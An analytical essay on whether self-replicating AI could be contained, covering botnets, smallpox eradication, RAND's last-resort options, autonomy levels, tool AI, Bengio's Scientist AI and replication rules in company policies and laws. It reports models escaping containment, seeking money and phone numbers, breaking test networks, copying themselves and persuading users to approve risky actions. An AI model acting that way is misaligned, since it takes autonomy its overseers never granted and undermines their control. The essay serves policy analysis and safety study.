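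The Mozi botnet is a better guide to a population without an owner. It runs on routers, video recorders and similar devices, and each infected device can pass it on. In late 2023 either Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities sent out a kill switch, an update that replaced the malware with a program that did nothing. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies had counted 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. Mozi was spreading through the same security flaws as before, and there was no sign that anyone was maintaining it. If a replicator that can't plan or learn can survive a kill switch, a more capable one presumably could too, provided it could run on such cheap and neglected hardware.

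### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated. When governments agreed in 1966 to intensify the campaign against it, there were 10 to 15 million cases a year in 31 countries. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The Center for Global Development puts the cost at $98 million from international donors and $200 million from the affected countries.

The campaign first relied on mass vaccination, which was not enough everywhere. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* cites a 1969 survey in Central Java, which found that more than 95 per cent of the 23 million inhabitants had been vaccinated. The province still recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. Health workers then concentrated on finding each case, isolating the patient and vaccinating the contacts, as officials later did in Birmingham.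 For AI, the equivalent would be to search for machines running copies of the system and protect the machines those copies can reach, as well as asking everyone to install patches.

*Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists several features of the disease and the vaccine that made eradication possible. The table shows how AI copies compare on four of them.

| What helped against smallpox | Does it apply to AI copies? |
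|---|---|
| The virus infected only people, so animals could not reintroduce it | Partly. Large models need particular chips, but small ones run on many kinds of machine |
| It could not lie dormant in someone who had recovered | No. A file of weights can sit on a disk without power for years |
| Health workers could easily recognise the disease | Partly. A large model uses a lot of power and bandwidth, but somebody has to be watching |
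| A single dose of vaccine gave lasting protection | No. A patch closes one flaw, and an AI can look for another |

Even this campaign did not remove every copy. Laboratories kept samples, one of which presumably caused the Birmingham outbreak a year after the last natural case. The World Health Assembly set 1999 as the date for destroying the remaining stocks, but one American and one Russian laboratory still have the virus. Still, nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978. Safety required health workers to stop every chain of infection, but so far it has not required destroying the last guarded stocks.

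### Advantages on each side

People can stop an AI copy by cutting its power or network connection. The largest models would mostly have to run in large data centres, which their operators already monitor, and governments could narrow the search for copies further by tracking where advanced chips go.

Copying a large model also produces a lot of traffic. The weights that Palisade's agents moved were about 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. A company that transfers files that large every day might overlook one more, but most offices have no reason to send one.

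Defenders can use AI as well. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch flaws before an attacker uses them. They also recommend better detection, and dividing networks so that breaking into one machine does not give access to the rest. Defenders have the owners' permission to inspect their machines and can rent as much computing power as they can afford. But patches help only if owners install them, and most owners of the routers Mozi infected have not done so.

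The copies would be hard to stop mainly because they have no central point to shut down and can try a new attack when defenders close one way in. Stored backups also help, because a search for unusual activity will not find a file that nobody is running. If small models learn to spread across household devices, as Anthropic's October 2026 experiments suggest they might, cutting off data centres would no longer be enough.

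Governments may also lose time identifying the attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the American president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to establish who was responsible. A government that suspected a foreign state would respond very differently from one that knew the attackers had no owner.

On this evidence, defenders would have a good chance of stopping a model that needs a data centre from spreading further, and of removing most of its copies. Their chances look much worse against a model that runs on cheap devices. In either case, they probably could not delete every stored copy of the model.

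### RAND's study of last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It covers only options that could work globally and that one country could carry out alone at short notice.

One option for shutting down a spreading system is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. A single blast produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 blasts, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The attack would probably wreck power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

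An electromagnetic pulse attack might not work. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Nobody can measure the real effect without carrying out such an attack. If the AI recovered first, people would have knocked out the communications and electricity they needed to fight it.

The second option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks somebody could attempt in three ways:

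- **Routing.** The biggest network companies could all withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but the United States would need control of almost all these companies at once, and most are probably foreign.
- **Names.** The system that turns web addresses into numerical ones depends on 13 root servers. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, because other servers keep temporary records. But the names exist for people's convenience, and a capable AI might manage without them.
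- **Cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, besides satellites and private links, so the internet would slow down without stopping.

Any of these would disrupt banking, emergency services and industrial control systems. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would contain the AI but not eradicate it, and that people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet.

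Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other software. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would track down the rogue copies and delete them. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power from other people's machines. But a hunter under tight human control might be too constrained to win, and one with more freedom could become a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks software has a better chance than the other options, though he calls it highly speculative.

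He suggests combining the options, starting with hunters, then shutting down the internet, and using nuclear pulses only as a last resort. That order makes sense partly because the hunters need a working network to reach infected machines. But he doubts that even the combination would be enough, and concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and make joint plans before a crisis.

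The study is good evidence that the world has no off switch that would be safe to use. It is weaker evidence that nobody could stop a rogue AI, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating networks and cutting power to particular data centres. He expects these measures to be critical to any overall strategy, and they would do far less damage. They would also require many countries and companies to act together. The Conficker alliance managed this in under three weeks, but a fast-spreading AI might leave less time.

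### A bomb and the knowledge of how to build one

A government can find a bomb, guard it and take it apart. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and international inspectors later checked the material. The engineers still knew how to build the bombs, and nobody could have erased that knowledge. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium.

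A file of model weights is more like the knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb than the bomb itself. It costs almost nothing to copy, nobody can be sure of having destroyed every copy, and it does nothing without the right equipment. Controls on chips could therefore limit who runs the model, as controls on plutonium limit who builds a bomb, but they would be less effective because businesses all over the world already use suitable chips. Turning knowledge into a bomb also takes factories and usually years, whereas someone with the weights and the right machine can have the model running within hours.

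A running copy of an AI system can start a stored copy, while a bomb cannot build another bomb from a blueprint. If defenders managed to remove every running copy, that difference would largely disappear, because a person would have to run the stored files. With an open-weight model, anyone who had kept the download could do so.

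## Whether autonomy is inherent or chosen by designers

Whoever starts a stored model also decides what it may do. They choose whether it gets tools and passwords, whether it keeps notes between sessions, and which of its steps need approval. An operator can turn a chatbot into an agent that works unattended in an afternoon, without changing its weights. A bomb allows far less choice once engineers have designed and built it, because its yield then follows from its physics.

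Harari calls AI an agent and Margaryan calls it a tool, and each could be right about the same model in different settings. People use "autonomy" to mean several things, which designers control to very different degrees. Operators grant a system autonomy when they let it act without asking. Training may leave a model with a tendency to pursue goals, whatever its operators later allow. And a system might take autonomy that nobody gave it, for instance by stealing a password.

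### One model at five levels

Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and self-driving cars also have a scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels for AI agents by the role left to the user. To show that autonomy is a design decision, they describe one agent at every level, with the same model, tools and computer. Each time, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

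| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They edit a plan together and divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, asking for advice. The user can comment or pause it but not take over. |
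| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it needs something like a password or approval for an important step. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report alone. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off switch. |

Capability limits how far up this scale an agent can usefully go, because a weak model left alone with a hard task will fail. Feng and colleagues propose measuring this by running an agent alone, then adding human help until it reaches a target score. A better model needs less help, so its operators can grant it more autonomy, but they don't have to. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale, by Morris and colleagues, in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI progresses towards AGI. The two scales are compatible if progress makes the higher levels possible and people decide whether to use them.

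The danger also depends on what an agent can do. A model that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but little power. A model with access to a bank account has a lot of power, even if it has little autonomy because a person must approve every payment. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that designers decide whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. For example, a person can approve the release of a self-copying program with one click but cannot recall it afterward.

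Approval can also be a weak safeguard. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent able to earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as an agent that needs none. Users who approve requests all day may also stop reading them.

### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, for assuming that an AGI would have to be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reproduces part of his critique, offers Google Maps as a counterexample. Google Maps plans routes far better than he can, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick him, because it isn't trying to make him drive anywhere.

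Karnofsky compared a tool with an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then reports that action, with its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. He thought people should expect by default that this would be possible for AGI, since nearly all existing software could run as a tool.

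A tool's user gets a chance to reject a bad plan. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering, which comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would show both to its user, who would presumably notice the problem with the first.

This check gets weaker as plans get longer. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's original post, argued that most of the benefit of an AGI would come from big, complicated plans that people followed without really understanding them. Such a plan could do enormous harm even if people carried out every step. The AI may also be the most capable thing its owner has, so *Tools want to become agents* suggests that a tool's best plan for reaching a goal may be to let the AI act by itself, in which case a user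 who refused would have to accept a worse plan.

Karnofsky had also heard the argument that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals did. He replied that a programmer this reckless, much like the careless builder in the proliferation argument, would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so security measures were needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply implies that tool AI reduces the danger only from developers who choose to build it.

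Eric Drexler, who had come to see free-living assemblers as pointless, later made a similar argument about AI agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he expects AI development to produce a huge range of services, including the development of new services. A translation service could be better than any human translator without having aims in the wider world. He argues that the services together could do whatever people wanted from an AGI, so a single all-purpose agent would add nothing of compelling value. But he warns that the services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, and says researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

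Margaret Mitchell and colleagues go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), arguing that developers should not build fully autonomous agents because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They cite nuclear false alarms in which people checked a computer's warning against other evidence and found it was wrong. Like Karnofsky and Drexler, they treat autonomy as something developers can limit.

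### The pressure to remove the person

A short program is enough to turn a model that only predicts text into an agent:

1. Send the model the goal, the commands it may use and a record of everything so far.
2. Ask it for the next command.
3. Run the command and add the result to the record.
4. Go back to the first step, unless the model reports that it has finished.

In Karnofsky's terms, the loop replaces "report" with "execute". The separation he relied on to make execution easy to leave out also makes it easy to add. Anybody who downloads an open-weight model can add the loop, whatever its developer intended. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that models used only for planning could make later agents more dangerous, because whoever built the agent would have an excellent planner ready to use.

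People often hand over control gradually. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described first writing a program that answers a question, then letting it act with as little human input as possible once its answers prove reliable. The administrator had learned from many errors how to do this safely but still got surprises.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will keep pushing people toward more autonomous AI. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

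Suppose a job takes 100 actions of one second each, and a person needs a minute to approve each action. The job takes 100 seconds without approvals and about an hour and 42 minutes with them. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the unsupervised job takes 10 seconds, but the supervised one still takes about an hour and 40 minutes. Users therefore gain more from removing the person as the AI improves.

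But designers may not need to remove the person completely. If only two of the 100 actions matter enough to need approval, the original job takes less than four minutes. Level 4 designs work this way and lose much less speed than the argument implies. Their weakness is that a person or program has to recognise in advance which actions matter.

Keeping a person in charge of each decision can also come to make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of chess played with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

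The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about commercial incentives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can keep control of AI without approving every step, using methods such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. Companies have reason to use these methods because customers don't want an unreliable product. The self-driving car company Waymo, for example, has outlasted rivals with worse safety records. This argument is good for accidents that are frequent and visible enough to ruin a company, but much weaker for a rare catastrophe, since a careless builder may do good business for years before one happens.

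So far, the market has mostly developed as Gwern expected. The AI Scientist, which Feng and colleagues cited in 2025 as an example of a Level 5 agent, takes a research project from the first idea to a finished paper. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that *Nature* published research on the system in March 2026, and that one of the system's papers had passed peer review for a workshop. The British research funder ARIA is also experimenting with AI in science. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to plan more, though it calls these "early shoots". Andon's AI-run shops are another example of the trend.

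In September 2026, however, *Defining AI Agents* still described fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. Whether any exist depends largely on how "fully autonomous" is defined. The AI Scientist needs no help during a project, but people start it, pay for its computing and can switch it off.

These products count against Drexler's view that general-purpose agents would offer little of value. They don't show that autonomy is inherent, because in every case somebody decided to grant it. Many developers will probably keep granting it, but rules or liability could change that choice.

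### Agency learned in training

Withholding tools from a model does not remove any goals it has learned. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. They suggest two sources. A model trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives along with human knowledge, and reinforcement learning may then teach it to produce whatever has the desired effect on the people or programs judging it.

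*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the stronger position that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

Training on long tasks gives this claim some support. If each step of a task has a 5 per cent chance of presenting an obstacle, a model that gives up at the first one will finish about 60 per cent of ten-step tasks but only 0.6 per cent of 100-step tasks. When developers reward only finished tasks, training on longer tasks therefore favours persistence much more strongly. Developers who want a model to work around a missing file may end up with one that also works around a missing permission.

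*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) divides agency into keeping the same preferences across tasks, operating without supervision, and continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles. Operators can control supervision directly. The other two depend largely on training, which developers can also control. Anthropic, for instance, had a version of Mythos 5 that was trained to give up at legitimate obstacles, but chose to release the other version.

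Training can also produce tendencies that developers didn't ask for, such as o3's growing tendency to follow its grader instead of its developers. Learned agency is only partly a design choice, because developers choose the training data and rewards but cannot yet specify exactly what a model will learn from them.

Gwern doubts that an AI could be highly intelligent without agency. An agent can always do what a tool does by limiting itself to giving answers, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. Gwern adds that models learn better when they can choose which data to study, which parts of an image to examine, or how long to think about a question.

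The first argument is valid, but it concerns the best possible agent. It doesn't show how far behind a tool would be, or that a real agent would limit itself to answering when it should. The second relies on a very broad sense of "agency". A program that chooses where to look in a photograph makes a decision, but that gives it no tendency to rent servers or resist shutdown. Language models also get most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting in the world. Gwern's more worrying observation is that GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents well after learning only from text.

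### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt at a capable AI without goals is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict the world without preferring one outcome to another. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero describes agency as depending on intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

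Bengio and colleagues set out the design in 2026. Software first rewrites the training text to record who said what. For example, "Red is the best color" becomes a record that a particular person said so. Only things like measurements, completed computations and proofs count as established facts. The model should then learn to explain why people say things rather than to say them itself.

Developers then train the model to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given all this evidence. Under a rule called consequence invariance, they never reward it for what happens when someone uses its predictions. The model may predict that an answer would cause a panic, but training gives it no incentive to cause or prevent one.

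Separate code, which people can inspect, handles any actions. It also uses the model's own estimates to decide whether to release an answer. If *p* is the probability of some specified harm, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The code withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ *α*

where designers choose the limit *α*. An answer that raised the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 would add about 2.3 to the log-odds, so a limit of 2 would block it.

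People have long worried that AIs that only answer questions might make self-fulfilling predictions. A forecast of a bank run, for example, can start one. Bengio and colleagues reply that their model learns from a fixed set of data, so it gets no reward if a published forecast later comes true. If several different forecasts would each come true if published, code outside the model chooses between them by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with the least expected harm.

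Training might still produce a dangerous model by accident. The team's main theorem limits that probability:

P(dangerous model) ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible untrained models are sorted into groups by their score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous models in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous models within a group. If dangerous models are extremely rare and training does not increase their share, the product of *R* and *C* is tiny.

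The team illustrates the rarity with a safety filter for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose causing a particular large-scale harm would require the filter to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of models would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of models making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

That number is reassuring almost entirely because the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. A model that had learned one wrong rule about a certain kind of conversation might make all 10,000 mistakes together, in which case the share could be as high as 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. But they have not established that *R* is small for any specific scenario, and nobody can directly calculate *R* or *C* for a real model. *Some Thoughts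 on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short and that even a successful version would have the same alignment failures as agents.

The project has so far made more progress on theory than on a working system. The 2026 design lists requirements for the software that rewrites the training text but doesn't include a finished algorithm for it. In November, Be Giant still described the AI as something Bengio's colleagues were building. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is now researching such agents.

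If Scientist AI worked, it would be strong evidence that high intelligence doesn't require goals, but it would not stop anyone from putting the predictor in a loop and giving it a goal. Its makers also want it to screen the actions of other companies' agents, and *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining it with independent checks on the whole system. These protections could help developers who install them, but careless developers are the least likely to do so.

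### Autonomy a system takes for itself

A system takes autonomy when it gets access, permissions or running time that its operators did not intend. Human error gave Mythos 5 its internet connection, but the model tried to extend its own reach by looking for money and a phone number. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes other incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks.

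Designers choose barriers such as isolated networks and spending limits, but whether those barriers hold depends partly on how good the system is at getting past them. A barrier that contains one model may therefore not contain its successor. Stored plutonium doesn't help thieves get past its guards. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, broke through a hardened test network in every run, though no defenders were watching.

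A system could also circumvent human supervision. Feng and colleagues ask how a misaligned agent might exploit an inattentive user by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions. The records would show that the user had granted every permission, even though the agent had persuaded them to do so.

Even so, earlier design choices affect how easily a system can take more autonomy. The Claude models that attacked real organisations could already run commands without asking anyone. A model that can only display text has to persuade a person to act for it, which is harder and gives people more chances to notice. Yudkowsky's protein example assumes that a sufficiently capable AGI would need little more than email. Nobody knows whether he is right, because no such system exists yet.

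Even if he is wrong and AGI doesn't have to be highly autonomous, careless builders would be poorly placed to keep control and could end up building it that way anyway. Their customers would push for wide permissions, and the builders might skip both the training that makes a model stop at obstacles and the barriers that contain it if it doesn't stop.

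## Rules against autonomy and replication, and whom they reach

Governments can limit how much autonomy builders choose to give an AI system. Lawmakers have started to name self-replication as a risk. As of December 2026, however, the main laws on advanced AI only require companies to assess and report on such risks, and none forbids building a model that can copy itself.

### What the laws require

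*Recital 110* of the European Union's AI Act lists, among the risks of general-purpose AI, models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'". It adds that the danger depends partly on a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools, which designers largely control. The recitals form the Act's preamble and help courts interpret the law, but they impose no duties.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting that duty for general-purpose AI (GPAI), lists 14 kinds of capability that can create systemic risk, including self-replication, long-term planning and evading human oversight. It lists propensities such as power-seeking separately, and includes the level of human oversight in a third list, which covers the conditions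 in which people use a model.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), companies that sign the code must always consider four risks, including loss of control. The code defines this as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication as a possible cause. It also classes a model that removes its own weights from secure storage as an insider threat, alongside industrial spies and disgruntled employees.

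A company may still release a model that can replicate. It has to decide whether the risk is acceptable by its own written criteria and explain the decision to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts a model evading the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

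The Chinese standards committee TC260 listed self-replication and the seizure of outside resources among possible future dangers in its 2024 AI governance framework. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) quotes a later TC260 warning that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" towards improving itself. TC260's documents are guidance. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, mostly concern services offered to the public and the content they produce.

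### How two companies moved their thresholds

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, AI companies' own safety policies became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that rewrites its thresholds also changes part of what the law requires of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their thresholds on replication.

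Anthropic (2023) promised in the first version of its policy to add safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Autonomous replication was one of the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, a set of safeguards against misuse and the theft of model weights. Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would run more tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would not apply automatically. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for ASL-3.

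By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Replication appeared only as an example of a related ability that might deserve similar attention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, has neither a checkpoint nor a replication threshold, and its changelog gives no separate reason for the omission. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The other two cover AI that could commit sabotage in sensitive positions and AI that automates research. The July revision keeps these four topics.

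In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication from its tracked categories to a research category, so that risk can no longer hold up a release, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes. OpenAI explained that a tracked risk must meet several criteria, such as being plausible and measurable, and that the research categories did not yet meet them all.

The table sets these dates beside the test results.

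| Date | Policy | Ability at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic makes replication a trigger for ASL-3 | Agents finish only the easiest of METR's 12 tasks |
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns the trigger into a checkpoint | In December, two open-weight models copy themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials, with direct access to the target machine |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves replication to a research category | Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 RepliBench task families |
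| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the checkpoint | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6, which later breaks into a weak target and installs another model in 81 per cent of runs |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's revised policy still has no replication threshold | Z.ai has just released GLM-5.2, which later completes a simplified replication test in four of five trials |

There are decent arguments for the companies' decision to remove a warning line as models approached it, although it looks bad. METR, which does not sell AI models, also decided in November 2024 not to prioritise rogue replication. Anthropic argued in May 2025 that the danger from AI that automates research came mainly from sabotage inside the company and generally did not depend on stolen weights. That same month, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 anyway, because of the risk of biological weapons.

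Anthropic rejected a threshold at the levels of replication ability it first considered, but its reasoning leaves open the possibility that a higher level would matter. No later version of the policy fills this gap by specifying that level, although models have improved greatly since.

Anthropic's reason for loosening its policy as a whole resembles the proliferation argument. It writes that if careful companies paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong safety measures, though it says it might pause in other cases.

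### Red lines

A red line is a prohibition that a company could not rewrite. Scientists from China and the West have promoted the idea through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records an early recommendation that, if a red line is crossed, the system and all its copies should be shut down immediately. The botnet takedowns suggest that this would be very hard once a system had spread, so the line has to apply before then.

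IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed in Beijing, proposed a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not violate the ban. Governments would register large training runs, and a country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found its rules good enough.

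The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Segerie, who warned that an adaptable escaped model might be impossible to eradicate, was a lead organiser, and Harari signed the call. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but its examples include a ban on AI systems capable of replicating without explicit human authorisation. As of early December, governments had not announced an agreement.

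Both proposals are worded to prohibit an ability, which is a problem because anyone can already download models that have some of it. In Palisade's test, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed three break-ins and copied itself three times after a single prompt. If that counts as replicating without human assistance, developers have already crossed the Beijing line, and nobody can recall the weights.

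It is also unclear whose approval would count. A criminal who tells a worm to spread has explicitly authorised it. The Beijing wording would still forbid that worm, because it requires human assistance as well as approval, but the example in the Global Call might not. A clearer rule would forbid running a system that copies itself onto computers without the owners' consent. Doing this deliberately is already a crime in most countries, so the rule would add a duty on developers and operators to prevent it from happening by accident.

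### Autonomous weapons as a precedent

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

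The talks are a useful precedent because they concern autonomy itself. Many governments want to treat a drone that needs a person's approval to fire differently from one that doesn't, even if both carry the same warhead. If the experts can agree on a definition, they will show that autonomy is not too vague a property for international law to address.

But a software setting may determine whether a drone waits for approval, and inspectors would struggle to check a setting that an operator could change in minutes. The same is true of an AI agent. Armies at least have commanders and written rules of engagement, whereas anyone with an open-weight model can turn it into an agent at home. The talks are also slow. If the length of the tasks AI models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in the two years the experts have.

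Governments have moved faster on the narrower question of whether AI should control nuclear weapons. MIRI notes that in November 2024 Xi Jinping publicly agreed with President Biden that it should not. Few states have nuclear weapons, and none has an obvious reason to want a machine to launch them. AI agents that work without supervision are a commercial product, so states would give up far more by promising to avoid them.

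### Builders outside the rules

The proliferation argument holds even if only one builder is careless, and a rule may have little effect on a builder who ignores it or lives where it does not apply. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on a Future of Life Institute website.

Suppose 50 builders each have a 2 per cent chance of releasing a misaligned system. The chance of at least one release is then 64 per cent. If strict rules cut each builder's chance to 0.1 per cent for 15 of them, the overall chance falls only to 51 per cent. Eliminating the risk from those 15 entirely would hardly lower it further. Extending the same strict rules to 45 builders would bring it down to 14 per cent.

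The calculation treats all builders alike, so it understates how much risk the rules would cover. The 15 would probably be the largest companies and the first able to build AGI. If nobody else could build it for a decade, rules for those companies would cover most of the risk during that decade.

The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed reported that Meta had called the code too restrictive and refused to sign, and that no Chinese companies were on the first list. A company that refuses must still show compliance with the AI Act by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. But the Act applies only to models that companies offer in the EU, and European regulators have little power over a developer with no business there.

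Z.ai, a Beijing company that has not signed the code, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its general ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It rates its hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, which was then four months old and did best in Palisade's experiment.

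Z.ai signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and its model GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests. But the model never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Users who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards anyway, as CAISI notes, so the careless person may be a customer the developer has never heard of.

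### Controls on chips and cloud services

Some controls restrict access to things a builder needs, so they don't depend on the builder's goodwill. They still need cooperation from others, such as chipmakers, cloud companies and the governments that supervise them.

Chip controls have delayed builders more than they have stopped them. The United States put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025, restricting exports of American technology to the company. Seventeen months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Its founder, Jie Tang, said it would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. A delay of a few months does not prevent proliferation, but it has some value if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the leading closed models find.

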